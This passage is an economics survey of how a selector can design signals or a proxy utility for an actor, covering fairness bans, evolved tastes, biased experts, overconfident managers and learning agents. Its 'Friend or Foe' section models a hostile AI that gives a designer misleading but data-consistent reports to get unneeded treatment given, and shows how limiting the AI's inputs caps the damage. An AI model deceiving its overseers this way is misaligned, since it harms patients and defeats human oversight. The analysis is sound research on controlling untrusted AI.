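Liang and colleagues show that banning an input can be the regulator's best choice. In their example, two groups are equally large, and half of each group is qualified. A test is always right for the first group and right 60 per cent of the time for the second. The organisation wants to make as few mistakes as possible.

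| What the algorithm receives | Error, first group | Error, second group |
|---|---|---|
| No test results | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full test results | 0 | 0.4 |
| Test results with noise for the first group only | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If both groups' results must be treated alike, a regulator who cares mainly about the gap between the groups' errors will ban the test, because any useful information from it reduces the first group's errors more. But a regulator who can use group identity to prepare the signal can reverse the first group's results 40 per cent of the time, which gives both groups an error of 0.4. This is better than the ban for every regulator, because errors fall in both groups and the gap stays at zero.

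In general, if the regulator can use group identity in this way, excluding any other relevant input leaves them worse off, whatever weight they give to equality. An input is relevant if, in each group, it changes which decision is best for some people whose other characteristics are the same. With the input, the regulator can improve on any outcome possible without it, reducing the error in at least one group or the gap between groups without increasing any of the three.

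Excluding group identity itself is worse for every regulator only if the remaining inputs are balanced between the groups, meaning that each group's best algorithm makes fewer errors for that group than for the other. If both algorithms make fewer errors for the same group, some regulators lose nothing by excluding identity, because the worse-off group's best algorithm already gives the result they want. Both theorems assume that the organisation does at least as well with either group's best algorithm as with no information.

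Data are needed to tell whether real inputs are balanced. Liang and colleagues use records of 48,784 patients to study algorithms that predict who will have an unusually high number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm that was best for Black patients had error rates of 4.2 per cent for them and 1.9 per cent for White patients, while the one that was best for White patients had rates of 4.9 and 1.8 per cent. Both algorithms were more accurate for White patients, so at least one regulator would do no worse if race were excluded from these inputs. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) develops a statistical test of whether excluding an input completely is optimal.

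These theorems compare a ban with the best possible signal, which may involve adding noise to one group's data but not the other's. A regulator who can only ban an input or allow it in full may still prefer the ban. In the example, full use of the test leaves errors of 0 and 0.4, and a regulator who cares only about the gap would prefer errors of 0.5 in both groups. Adding noise by group may also be controversial, since two people with identical records could have different chances of a yes, even though the algorithm never sees which group they belong to.

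## Why a selector may want the proxy to differ from the true utility

The models so far take the actor's proxy utility, V, as fixed. A selector who could design V should set it equal to U if the actor reads its signals correctly, knows everything the selector knows and uses no resources to get information. Xu proves that more misalignment never helps the selector when the actor reads a given signal correctly. When one of the three conditions fails, a V that differs from U can produce better results as measured by U.

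### Why organisms want food as well as offspring

In most of this work, the selector is natural selection and the actor is an organism. U is reproductive success, and V is whatever the organism enjoys or dislikes. Organisms whose tastes lead them to leave more offspring become more common. So in a stable environment, the tastes that spread are the ones a selector maximising U would choose, even though natural selection has no intentions.

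People want food for its own sake, though it contributes to reproductive success only by keeping them alive and healthy. An organism that cared only about offspring, and understood the world, would simply eat whenever eating helped it reproduce. People will also give up expected offspring for other things, and Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point to the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and fertility fell.

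One explanation is that an individual has too few offspring to learn from. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) considers an individual who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown odds, like a gambler facing several slot machines. If the individual's utility reflects how many offspring each result produces on average, a simple rule of thumb lets the individual adapt quickly to any odds.

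Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example of the alternative, learning directly from offspring. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and option B with probability 1/3; otherwise each produces one. An individual tries each option once and keeps the one that did better, tossing a coin after a tie. It settles on B a third of the time, so its later choices produce 1.56 offspring on average, against 1.67 for an individual born with a preference for A. With three trials of each option, it would still settle on B 21 per cent of the time, and the trials would produce nine offspring on average.

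In this account, the utility of food matches the offspring it can be expected to produce, so V contains food but still ranks actions as U does. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios leave out other evolutionary theorists' relevant ideas, which lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

### A taste that corrects misread signals

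*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) explains why the proxy V might reward an action beyond its expected effect on the true utility U.

- An organism can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. It succeeds, by surviving long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects.
- Both probabilities vary between situations, and the organism sees a noisy signal of each.
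- It turns both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one signal is much more reliable than the other.
- Success is worth 1 to the organism and failure 0. Accepting the option is worth an extra y, whatever happens afterwards.

Let D be the true gain from accepting, p − q, and let d be the organism's estimate of that gain. The organism accepts when d + y is above zero, but U is highest if it accepts whenever the expected value of D is above zero.

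The crucial restriction is that the agent must use the same rule for both signals. Bayes' rule gives less weight to an unreliable signal, but the agent can apply it only if it knows how reliable each signal is. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that tastes evolve more easily than such knowledge. Some individuals happen to like carrots slightly more than others do, and those with the most useful taste leave more offspring. An inborn understanding of vitamin A and its effects on health would require far more complicated changes to the brain.

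The best y depends on the cases where the organism is almost indifferent. Raising y slightly changes only the decisions where d is just below −y, turning rejections into acceptances. If the expected true gain in those cases is positive, the change increases the chance of success. If it is negative, lowering y would do so. The best y therefore satisfies

E[D | d = −y] = 0

provided that the expected true gain never falls as the organism's estimate rises.

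Suppose the expected true gain from eating is 0.1 + 0.5d, where d is the organism's estimate of the gain. If a reward of y for eating makes the organism accept whenever d is above −y, the best y makes the expected true gain zero at d = −y. Solving 0.1 − 0.5y = 0 gives y = 0.2. At an estimate of −0.1, the organism should accept because the expected true gain is 0.05, and the reward of 0.2 makes it accept. At an estimate of −0.3, the expected true gain is −0.05, and the organism still rejects. If its estimates are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, its chance of success is 0.175 higher than that of an organism that always rejects when y = 0, and 0.180 higher when y = 0.2. With y = 1 it always accepts, and the advantage falls to 0.100.

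If the organism reads its signals perfectly, the expected true gain equals d. The gain is therefore zero when d is zero, so the best y is 0. Such an organism eats because it understands what eating does for it, so an additional reward y would count the benefit twice. Because y depends on the action, it would also break the agreement between U and V.

The size of y need not reflect how valuable the action is or how the organism misjudges it on average. In the example, an organism whose estimates average 0.6 truly gains only 0.4 on average from eating. It overrates eating in general, but the best y still encourages it to eat because it underrates eating in the cases where y affects the decision. The best y also grows as the estimates become less informative. If the expected true gain were 0.1 + 0.1d, the best y would be 1, enough to override every estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that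 this is why people cannot go more than a few seconds without blinking, since they are unlikely to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

A taste can only partly offset the harm from misread signals. In another of their examples, p is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the organism observes it exactly. The other probability, q, is always 1/3, but the organism's signal of it is a random number from 0 to 1. The organism treats both signals as accurate. It succeeds 50 per cent of the time with y = 0 and 52.5 per cent of the time with the best y, which is 1/3. An organism that knew to ignore the useless signal would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time.

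A different rule for reading signals could make y unnecessary in this case. But if q varied between situations, any single rule would make y = 0 best for only one value of q.

### Why the options not chosen can matter

The same reward for eating may have to guide decisions in very different circumstances. A hunter may have good current information about the dangers of a particular hunt. But whether to eat a steak already at hand depends partly on the risk of famine, which is hard to judge after many years of plenty. The agent's estimate should therefore influence the decision to hunt more than the decision to eat.

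Samuelson and Swinkels show that utility can adjust for this by depending on options the organism sees but does not take. Let z be the utility of leaving a visible steak uneaten. The reward for accepting is y when the organism must hunt for the steak and y − z when the steak is in view.

In the example, q is 1/2 and the organism's signal of it is a random number from 0 to 1. The organism observes p exactly. On a hunt, p is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/8 to 1, while with a steak at hand it is equally likely to be anywhere from 3/8 to 3/4. The average of p is 9/16 in both situations, but the best reward is 1/8 for hunting and 3/8 for the steak. This requires z = −1/4, so an uneaten steak in view makes the organism worse off. The smaller reward for hunting gives the organism's judgement more influence there, where knowing p is more useful because it varies more.

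A negative z amounts to temptation. Someone who puts the cashews away before dinner would most like not to see them, but once they are on the table, would rather eat them than sit beside them and resist. Economists usually treat such preferences as irrational, because removing an option should never help. Here, the V that produces the highest U includes them.

Samuelson and Swinkels also construct an exception to this pattern, in which the organism needs a larger correction in the situation where it has better information. The theory therefore predicts particular tastes only when combined with detailed assumptions about what our ancestors knew, and those are hard to check.

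### When the selector knows something the actor does not

V can also usefully differ from U when the actor reads its signals perfectly but lacks some of the relevant information. Rayo and Robson distinguish two kinds of information that the best action depends on. Lasting facts about the environment, n, can shape tastes over many generations. Local facts, t, such as where the prey is today, are available only to the individual.

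They consider four scenarios, according to whether the individual knows n and whether its utility can change with t.

| | Utility can change with t | Utility cannot change with t |
|---|---|---|
| Individual knows n | Either remedy from the neighbouring cells works | Utility from offspring alone |
| Individual does not know n | Utility of 1 for the best action and 0 for all others | Utility from offspring plus a term for the action |

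People are not born knowing that immune compatibility with a partner matters for their children, though compatible partners seem to smell better to them. This counts against the scenarios in which the individual knows n. If utility changed completely with t, the individual would be an automaton with a built-in response to every circumstance. Rayo and Robson therefore regard the last scenario as the most realistic.

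Their theorem says that in this scenario a simple proxy leads the individual to the best action given both n and t:

V = U(x, ω) + A(x, n)

The action x is a number, such as how much to eat, and ω is the state. The theorem assumes that U is strictly concave in x, that higher values of n and t both make higher states more likely, and that a higher state makes raising x more worthwhile. A version for several actions also assumes that raising one action never makes raising another less worthwhile.

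The added term is built from the individual's mistakes at the margin. For each action z, let t(z, n) be the local information that would make z the best action given n. An individual who had only that local information would usually see some gain or loss in expected U from raising the action slightly above z. The slope of A at z is set to cancel it:

A(x, n) = −∫ E[U′(z, ω) | t(z, n)] dz

where the integral runs from 0 to x and U′ is the change in U per unit of action.

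To see why this works, consider an individual with local information t. The slope of its expected V at x is

E[U′(x, ω) | t] − E[U′(x, ω) | t(x, n)]

At the best action, t(x, n) equals t and the slope is zero. At a lower action, t(x, n) is below t, so the individual has more reason to raise the action than the second term accounts for, and the slope is positive. At a higher action, the slope is negative. Expected V therefore peaks at the best action.

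The formula becomes simple when U is −(x − ω)² and both n and t are estimates of ω with independent normal errors. Let their variances be v_n and v_t, and suppose nothing else is known about ω. Then the best proxy is

V = −(x − ω)² − (v_t / v_n)(x − n)²

Suppose v_n is 1, v_t is 3, n is 10 and t is 6. The best estimate of ω gives n three times the weight of t, so it is (3 × 10 + 6)/4 = 9. An individual who maximised U on its own information would choose 6. The added term penalises distance from 10 with a weight of 3, so the individual chooses 9 without knowing what the penalty represents. Its average loss is 0.75, compared with 3 if V equalled U and 1 if the individual always chose n.

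This individual has regret when judged on t alone, because 9 appears to be 9 units worse than 6, but 9 is 9 units better than 6 when judged on both n and t. Calculating regret from only the actor's information can therefore make a useful proxy look harmful.

The weight on the added term is a ratio of variances, so it depends on how much the individual knows and not on how much the action matters. In a 2014 revision of their paper, Rayo and Robson (2013) state as their main conclusion that ignorance of an outcome's significance determines the strength of the preference for it. The earlier draft gives the example of a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although river crossings are the greater danger over a whole trip. There is rarely a good reason to approach a bear, but crossing a river is often worthwhile, so the hiker's own judgement is more useful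 for rivers.

Samuelson and Swinkels make a related argument about snakes and mushrooms. In their example, each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise gives no sign of danger. Eating a poisonous mushroom is fatal 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the person ill. One mushroom is more dangerous than one crossing, but someone who falls ill stops eating the mushrooms. Someone who gets no warning and keeps crossing the swamp has a 63 per cent chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. Evolution should therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists even when a person believes the swamp is safe.

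Individuals can also learn about local conditions from each other. In an extension by Rayo and Robson, one individual acts and a second sees the action before choosing. The first action already reflects n, so the second individual's best proxy rewards staying close to that action. The second individual gives the first action a weight of 2/3 if n and t are equally precise, and 4/5 if n is three times as precise. Rayo and Robson use this to interpret experiments in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey, but learned to fear flowers much less readily.

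The theorem shows that such a proxy can be optimal, but it doesn't show that evolution had to produce one. Rayo and Robson acknowledge that other arrangements could lead to the same behaviour, and that the arrangement humans have may be an accident of their ancestry.

### Experts with deliberately different beliefs

An organisation can rarely design a person's utility, but it can choose whom to appoint. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) study a selector who appoints an expert to choose between two policies. There are two possible states, with a different policy right in each, and both parties value the right policy at 1 and the wrong one at 0. The expert can investigate before deciding, but only the expert bears the effort this takes. Experts differ only in how likely they think each state is before investigating.

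In the simplest version, the expert can give up a fixed amount of utility to learn which of two states is true. Suppose the selector gives the first state a probability of 0.7. An expert who shares this belief would be right 70 per cent of the time without investigating, so investigating is worth only 0.3 to them. It is worth 0.5 to an expert who considers the states equally likely. If investigating uses up 0.4 of utility, only the second expert does it, and so always chooses correctly.

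The main model lets experts choose what to investigate and how thoroughly. The cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. Experts then look mainly for evidence about the state they consider more likely, and an undecided expert no longer suits the selector perfectly. If the selector gives a state the probability m, the best expert gives it

√m / (√m + √(1 − m))

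This is about 0.60 when m is 0.7 and 0.75 when m is 0.9. The best expert leans the same way as the selector, but less strongly.

The next table shows the results for m = 0.7, at a cost where resolving an even question completely would take effort worth 0.63.

| Expert's probability for the first state | Correct in the first state | Correct in the second state | Correct overall, by the selector's belief |
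|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 56% | 88% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 56% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 96% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The expert at 0.8 does not investigate. The expert at 0.4 investigates as much as the one at 0.6, but the result is worse than with no investigation, because the evidence and the decisions favour the state that the selector considers less likely.

Ilinov and colleagues prove that a difference in preferences can replace the difference in beliefs. The selector can get the same choices from an expert who shares her beliefs but values some actions for their own sake. In the example, an expert with a belief of 0.7 behaves like the one with a belief of 0.6 if choosing the second policy is worth an extra 0.2 to him, whether or not that policy is right. This bonus has the same form as the organism's reward for eating.

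In the abstract of a revised version, Ilinov and colleagues say that the benefit of a small misalignment always outweighs the harm. An aligned expert already strikes the best balance between correct decisions and effort, so a small shift in beliefs hardly worsens that balance. But the shift changes how much the expert investigates, and the selector benefits from the extra effort without bearing any of it. If the expert's effort also reduced her own utility, she would do best with an expert who shared her beliefs.

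Limiting an agent's actions can also encourage it to investigate. Ilinov and colleagues describe a model by Szalay (2005) in which banning a safe option makes the agent find out which riskier option is right. In their own model, choosing the expert's beliefs typically works better than restricting the expert's options.

They also suggest a link to evolution. If natural selection favours correct decisions and disregards mental effort, people might come to treat a probability of 0.9 as 0.75, and one of 0.1 as 0.25. Psychologists have found a similar tendency in choices between gambles, where people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The resemblance is suggestive, but other models can also explain this tendency.

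### Overconfident employees

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a biased taste makes up for misread signals. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) studies the reverse, in which misreading signals makes up for a biased taste. The employee's preferences are fixed, and the organisation chooses among candidates who differ in how strongly they react to evidence. An overconfident employee believes the evidence is more accurate than it is. All candidates agree with the organisation about how often each state and each signal occurs.

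In one of Espitia's examples, a chief executive appoints a manager who is reluctant to punish poor performance to set a subordinate's reward. Suppose the subordinate is equally likely to have performed badly or well, and the manager sees a report that is right 80 per cent of the time. The executive's ideal reward is 0 for bad performance and 10 for good, while the manager's is 2 and 10. Each party loses the square of the difference between the actual reward and their ideal.

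| Who sets the reward | After a bad report | After a good report | Executive's avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive, if she saw the report | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| A manager who judges the report correctly | 3.6 | 8.4 | 1.36 |
| A manager who thinks it is right 87.5% of the time | 3 | 9 | 1.00 |

Both managers pay 1 too much on average. The well-calibrated one overpays by 1.6 after a bad report and 0.4 after a good one, while the overconfident one overpays by 1 each time. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, the executive prefers the overconfident manager's constant overpayment.

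With two states and two signals, an overconfident manager is best whenever the manager's ideal action changes less between the states than the executive's does. Here the manager's changes by 8 and the executive's by 10. A well-calibrated manager would be best if both changed by the same amount, and an underconfident one would be best if the manager's changed by more. Espitia gives the example of a risk manager at a nuclear plant who agrees with the director about serious dangers but wants too few precautions when the danger seems low. With more states and signals, the results for over- and underconfidence hold if the expected gap between the two ideals does not vary too much with the signal.

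Payment can reduce the average bias, which choosing an employee's beliefs cannot do. In the example, the executive could offer the manager 0.25 to set the reward at 2.5 after a bad report or 8.5 after a good one. The manager would accept, and the executive's loss, including the payment, would fall from 1.00 to 0.50. An extremely underconfident manager is never worth appointing, because the executive could make the decision herself without the report.

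Espitia wrote the paper partly to explain why firms hire and keep managers known to be overconfident. The model gives a possible reason, but it does not establish that firms choose managers for that reason. In other theories, overconfidence helps people commit to a strategy, gather information or take risks.

### When the environment changes

Each of these proxies corrects a particular defect in the actor, and can do harm when circumstances change. For example, food might become plentiful for the organism whose expected true gain from eating was 0.1 + 0.5d, so that the gain falls to −0.3 + 0.5d. The table shows how much its chance of success exceeds that of an organism that always rejects.

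| Reward for eating, y | When food is scarce | When food is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| 0 | 0.175 | −0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.180 | −0.060 |

The reward of 0.2 was best when food was scarce, but it improved the result by only 0.005 over no reward. When food is plentiful, the same reward makes the result 0.035 worse, and the organism would do better never to accept. The best y is then −0.6, a dislike of eating.

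The individual who chose 9 in the quadratic example faces a larger risk because its proxy pulls it towards 10. If the environment changes so that ω is 4, while t remains an accurate but noisy guide, the individual will choose 8.5 on average and lose about 20. An individual with V equal to U would ignore n and still lose only 3. The proxy does worse than U once n is wrong by more than about 2.2.

Rayo and Robson accept that the tastes they describe may no longer be optimal, particularly since the arrival of contraception. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of an urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter, which people today have good reason to resist. They advise treating a strong urge as evidence, rather than ignoring it, and asking whether the conditions that made it useful still apply. For example, pregnant women develop a distaste for some foods that contain toxins harmful to the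 fetus, and the distaste was useful long before anyone knew about the toxins.

An organisation can replace an employee much faster than evolution can change a taste, but it has to notice that the job has changed. Suppose the overconfident manager moves to a post where he and the executive have the same ideal rewards. He would set rewards of 1.25 and 8.75, while she would choose 2 and 8. The avoidable loss would be 0.56, compared with zero for a well-calibrated manager.

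## Choosing signals when the actor is not fully known

The best signals in the earlier examples often leave the actor indifferent between two actions. If the selector is even slightly wrong about what the actor already knows, how it reasons or what it wants, the actor may not take the action the selector expects.

### An actor with private evidence

In Xu's model, a selector designs an algorithm whose prediction both she and the actor see. She then either makes the decision herself or leaves it to the actor, who also has his own evidence. She knows how reliable that evidence is but never sees it. Xu's motivating case is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. The highest-scoring reports go forward automatically, and a social worker decides on the rest.

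Suppose an office values a correct decision at 1 and a wrong one at 0, so it wants an investigation whenever the probability that a child is in danger is at least 0.5. Investigations take effort, so the social worker starts one only at 0.7 or above. The office and the worker would choose differently on the same evidence when the probability falls between these two cutoffs, a range Xu calls the disagreement interval.

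Xu proves that leaving the decision to the worker is strictly better for the office if and only if the worker's two possible posteriors lie on opposite sides of this interval. The worker's evidence then changes the decision, and the office would agree with the choice either way. For example, suppose the algorithm puts the probability of danger at 0.6. If the worker's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, it moves the probability to 0.86 or 0.27, and the worker decides correctly in 80 per cent of cases. Always investigating would be correct in only 60 per cent. If the evidence is right 60 per cent of the time, the posteriors are 0.69 and 0.50, so the worker never investigates and is right in only 40 per cent of cases.

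A better-informed worker can make the office worse off. Suppose the algorithm puts the probability of danger at 0.8, so both parties would investigate without further evidence.

| Accuracy of the worker's evidence | Probability of danger after reassuring evidence | Correct if the worker decides | Correct if the office chooses who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| 65% | 0.68 | 65% | 80% |
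| 75% | 0.57 | 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.31 | 90% | 90% |

Reassuring evidence that is 60 per cent accurate is too weak to stop the worker from investigating. At 65 per cent accuracy, it does stop the worker, although the office would still want an investigation. The office gains from the worker's evidence only when that evidence is more than 80 per cent accurate.

Xu also proves that better evidence never hurts an office that is free to keep the decision. This guarantee no longer holds if a rule requires a person to make every decision. Xu reads the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act as imposing such a rule on high-risk systems, but the passage Xu quotes requires only effective human oversight, which need not mean that a person makes every decision.

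The office must also decide how informative to make the algorithm. Let μ be the probability of danger after the algorithm's prediction, and let H be the share of correct decisions the office can then expect if it picks the better decision maker. With a worker whose evidence is 80 per cent accurate,

- if μ is below 0.37, H is 1 − μ, because even alarming evidence would not bring the worker to 0.7
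- if μ is between 0.37 and 0.8, H is 0.8, because the worker follows the evidence
- if μ is above 0.8, H is μ, because the office does best to order an investigation itself.

H jumps from 0.63 to 0.80 at μ = 0.37. Xu assumes a limit on how informative the algorithm can be, because without one the office would reveal the state and never need the worker. The most informative algorithm within that limit is best if and only if a convex curve can pass through three points on the graph of H: the two at the algorithm's posteriors and the one at the top of the jump. If the jump lies between the two posteriors, this means its top must not be above the line joining the other two points.

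Suppose the prior is 0.6 and the most informative algorithm moves it to 0.3 or 0.9 with equal probability. H is 0.7 and 0.9 at these posteriors, so the average is 0.80, which is no better than having no algorithm. The line between the two points is only 0.72 high at the jump, so the condition fails. The best algorithm keeps the alarming prediction at 0.9 but raises the reassuring one from 0.3 to 0.37, which increases the average to 0.84. If the algorithm could reach 0.1 and 0.9, the line would be at 0.9 and the most informative version would be best.

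When the algorithm gives a reassuring prediction of 0.3, the worker ignores alarming evidence. At 0.37, the worker is only just willing to act on it, which makes the design fragile. If the worker's evidence is 75 per cent accurate instead of 80, alarming evidence raises the probability only to 0.64, and the worker never investigates these cases. The share of correct decisions then falls to 0.75, below the 0.80 that the most informative algorithm would still achieve. Xu leaves estimating real workers' biases and information to future research.

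### An actor that learns from experience

An actor may also lack the knowledge or skill to apply Bayes' rule. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies an actor who doesn't know the signal structure, and may not know the prior, but learns over many rounds which action gives the highest V after each signal. The paper assumes that the actor's average V ends up close to what the best fixed response to each signal would have given. Computer scientists call the shortfall "regret", but it measures the actor's loss in V, not the selector's loss in U.

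If the selector uses the same signal structure in every round, a learning actor behaves on average like one whose expected V is within a small δ of the maximum. The selector doesn't need to be able to commit, because the actor responds to its experience of the signals rather than to a promise about them.

Lin and Chen's two-action example has the same incentives as the case of the prosecutor and the judge, in which 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and the best investigation incriminates 60 per cent. Under V, the judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting the defendants incriminated, so the prosecutor cannot count on any convictions.

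The prosecutor can create a safety margin by incriminating fewer innocent people. Suppose the investigation incriminates a share 0.6 − x of defendants, including all the guilty. Convicting them gives the judge an expected V of 0.3 − (0.3 − x) = x more than acquitting them. A judge whose expected V is within δ of the maximum can therefore acquit at most a fraction δ/x of them. The conviction rate is at least

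(0.6 − x)(1 − δ/x)

which is highest when x = √(0.6δ). The guaranteed rate is then 0.6 − 2√(0.6δ) + δ.

| δ | Share of defendants incriminated | Probability that they are guilty | Guaranteed conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 0.507 | 58.5% |
| 0.001 | 57.6% | 0.521 | 55.2% |
| 0.01 | 52.3% | 0.574 | 45.5% |

Making δ a hundred times smaller reduces the loss of convictions only about tenfold, from 14.5 percentage points to 1.5. The limit on the judge's errors applies to the average, so the judge can ignore a substantial fraction of the incriminating results as long as each mistake is small. A judge whose action was within δ of the best one after every result would be much easier to persuade. With δ = 0.01, a probability of guilt just above 0.505 would be enough for a conviction, and the conviction rate would be 59.4 per cent.

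Lin and Chen prove that, in general, the selector's loss is at most proportional to √δ if every state is possible and every action of the actor is strictly best at some belief. Standard learning algorithms have a total shortfall that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so δ shrinks in inverse proportion to that square root. Halving the bound on the selector's loss therefore takes 16 times as many rounds.

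A selector who changes the signals over time can exploit some learners. Many common algorithms favour the action with the highest total past payoff after a given signal. In one of Lin and Chen's examples, the selector reverses the meaning of two signals halfway through, while the actor's totals still reflect the old meaning. They calculate that the selector gets about 0.5 per round, compared with 0 from the best fixed structure. This figure requires one of the selector's payoffs to be 0, but their table gives −2, which would cancel the gain. Other algorithms also check, for each action taken after each signal, whether a different action would have been better. Against these, the selector can beat the best fixed structure by at most an amount proportional to δ.

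### An AI that may be hostile

Uncertainty about what the other party wants is harder to handle with a safety margin. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a designer who can consult an AI about which patients to treat but does not know whether it is aligned or hostile. The designer chooses which patient attributes the AI sees. The AI only reports how those attributes relate to the need for treatment. The designer then treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment.

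Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. An aligned AI reports the truth, and a hostile one tries to minimise the designer's payoff. The designer knows the size of each group and, from past data, what share of patients need treatment. The hostile AI's report must agree with these facts, or the designer will detect the lie.

Suppose 40 per cent of patients need treatment. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. The AI sees an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the designer gets 0.4. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This agrees with the past data, because two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent.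 The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

The designer can limit the damage by choosing an attribute that isolates fewer patients. The next table gives the worst and best payoffs. The worst case combines a hostile AI with the least favourable relation between the attribute and patients' need, and the best case combines an aligned AI with the most favourable relation.

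| Share of patients the attribute isolates | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 19% | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| 20% | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| 30% | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| 40% | −0.60 | 0.40 |

If the attribute isolates 19 per cent of patients, a hostile AI can get only those patients treated. To get the other 81 per cent treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them need it. But that would be 40.5 per cent of all patients, which contradicts the data. If the attribute isolates 20 per cent, the AI can report, without contradicting the data, that exactly half of the remaining 80 per cent need treatment. The designer is then indifferent and treats all of them. In the worst case, 60 per cent of all patients get treatment they don't need and 20 per cent get treatment they do need, for a payoff of −0.40.

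Fudenberg and Liang describe the designer's options with an efficient frontier, the set of worst-case and best-case pairs in which neither payoff can improve without the other getting worse. For this population it consists of two straight lines joining three points:

- The distrust point, (0, 0), gives the AI no useful attribute.
- The hedge point, (−0.2, 0.2), is the limit of isolating slightly less than 20 per cent.
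- The trust point, (−0.6, 0.4), isolates 40 per cent.

Each unit of best-case gain adds one unit to the worst-case loss between distrust and hedge, and two units between hedge and trust. The designer reaches the points between hedge and trust by choosing at random between the attributes at those two ends. Choosing them with equal probability gives approximately (−0.4, 0.3), which is better than the (−0.5, 0.3) from isolating 30 per cent.

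Let α be the weight on the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang suggest interpreting α as the probability that the AI is hostile. The trust point is worth 0.4 − α and the hedge point 0.2 − 0.4α, so the designer should trust the AI if α is below 1/3, hedge if α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and give the AI nothing if α is above 1/2.

The hedge point disappears when fewer than a third of patients need treatment. The designer can then isolate a share of patients as large as the share in need without letting a hostile AI get the remaining patients treated. With 25 per cent in need, an attribute that isolates 1 per cent of patients limits the worst-case loss to 0.01. The designer doesn't know how the attribute relates to need, so cannot ensure that the AI uses it well, but can limit how many patients it affects. The isolated patients can form one rare group or several that add up to the same share.

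When the designer already divides patients into subgroups, such as age brackets, the same analysis applies to each. Fudenberg and Liang show that, as α rises, the designer should hedge first in the subgroups where the share of patients needing treatment is furthest from half. In their example, 65 per cent of the first subgroup and 52 per cent of the second need treatment. The designer treats everyone in both by default, and hedging lets the AI withhold treatment from at most 30 per cent of the first subgroup and 4 per cent of the second. By their formula, hedging becomes worthwhile at an α of 0.125 in the first subgroup and about 0.48 in the second.

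The designer may also know limits on how much an attribute can reveal. If at most a third of patients need treatment and α is in a middle range, the best attributes can prove that some patients need treatment but can never prove that others do not. For example, if 20 per cent need treatment and α is 1/2, the best attribute isolates a group of about 11 per cent of patients, all of whom may need treatment. At least 11 per cent of the patients in each group need it, so a hostile AI cannot direct treatment only to patients who don't. The worst case is −0.083 and the best case is 0.106, so the designer gains slightly on average. The AI remains worth consulting until α reaches 0.625, compared with 0.5 without such limits. This assumes that the designer can find an attribute with these properties without knowing how it relates to need.

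### How much depends on an exact opponent

The cap on the damage holds even if the AI is not an exact opponent. The hostile AI picks the most harmful report that agrees with the data, so an AI with any other goal can do no more harm if its report also agrees with the data. In the example of the groups of 40 and 60 per cent, an AI that wanted to treat as many patients as possible would have the same effect as the hostile one, since the larger group is the most it can get treated.

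The cap depends on the designer making the final decision. Suppose 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the attribute isolates 1 per cent. A hostile AI that could order treatment itself could treat the other 99 per cent without persuading anyone. If all of the isolated patients needed treatment, 24 per cent of the population would get treatment they needed and 75 per cent would get treatment they did not. The payoff would be −0.51 instead of −0.01.

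How willing the designer should be to consult the AI depends heavily on the misaligned AI's objective. Suppose again that 40 per cent of patients need treatment and that the attribute isolates 10 per cent of patients. All of the isolated patients need treatment with probability 0.4, matching the overall share, and none do with probability 0.6. The designer follows the AI's report.

| What the AI wants | When the isolated group gets treatment | Expected payoff |
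|---|---|---|
| What the designer wants | when it needs treatment | 0.04 |
| The opposite | when it does not | −0.06 |
| As many treatments as possible | always | −0.02 |
| As few treatments as possible | never | 0 |

If the AI could be either aligned or an exact opponent, the designer should consult it only if the probability of misalignment is below 40 per cent. The limit is 67 per cent if the misaligned AI instead wants as many treatments as possible. A misaligned AI that wants as few as possible does no harm here, because the designer would have treated nobody anyway. Fudenberg and Liang's limit of 50 per cent differs from these because they pair the aligned AI with the most favourable facts and the hostile AI with the least favourable.

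Their result about which attributes are best also relies on there being only two types of AI, aligned and hostile. They prove that an attribute with two values is always enough, because a finer one doesn't let an aligned AI offer anything more and may give a hostile AI more ways to lie. They note that this argument fails if a third type is only partly aligned. They leave that case to future work, along with the case where the designer consults the AI repeatedly, which could let the designer learn from how treated patients fare.

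### Rules that work for any bias

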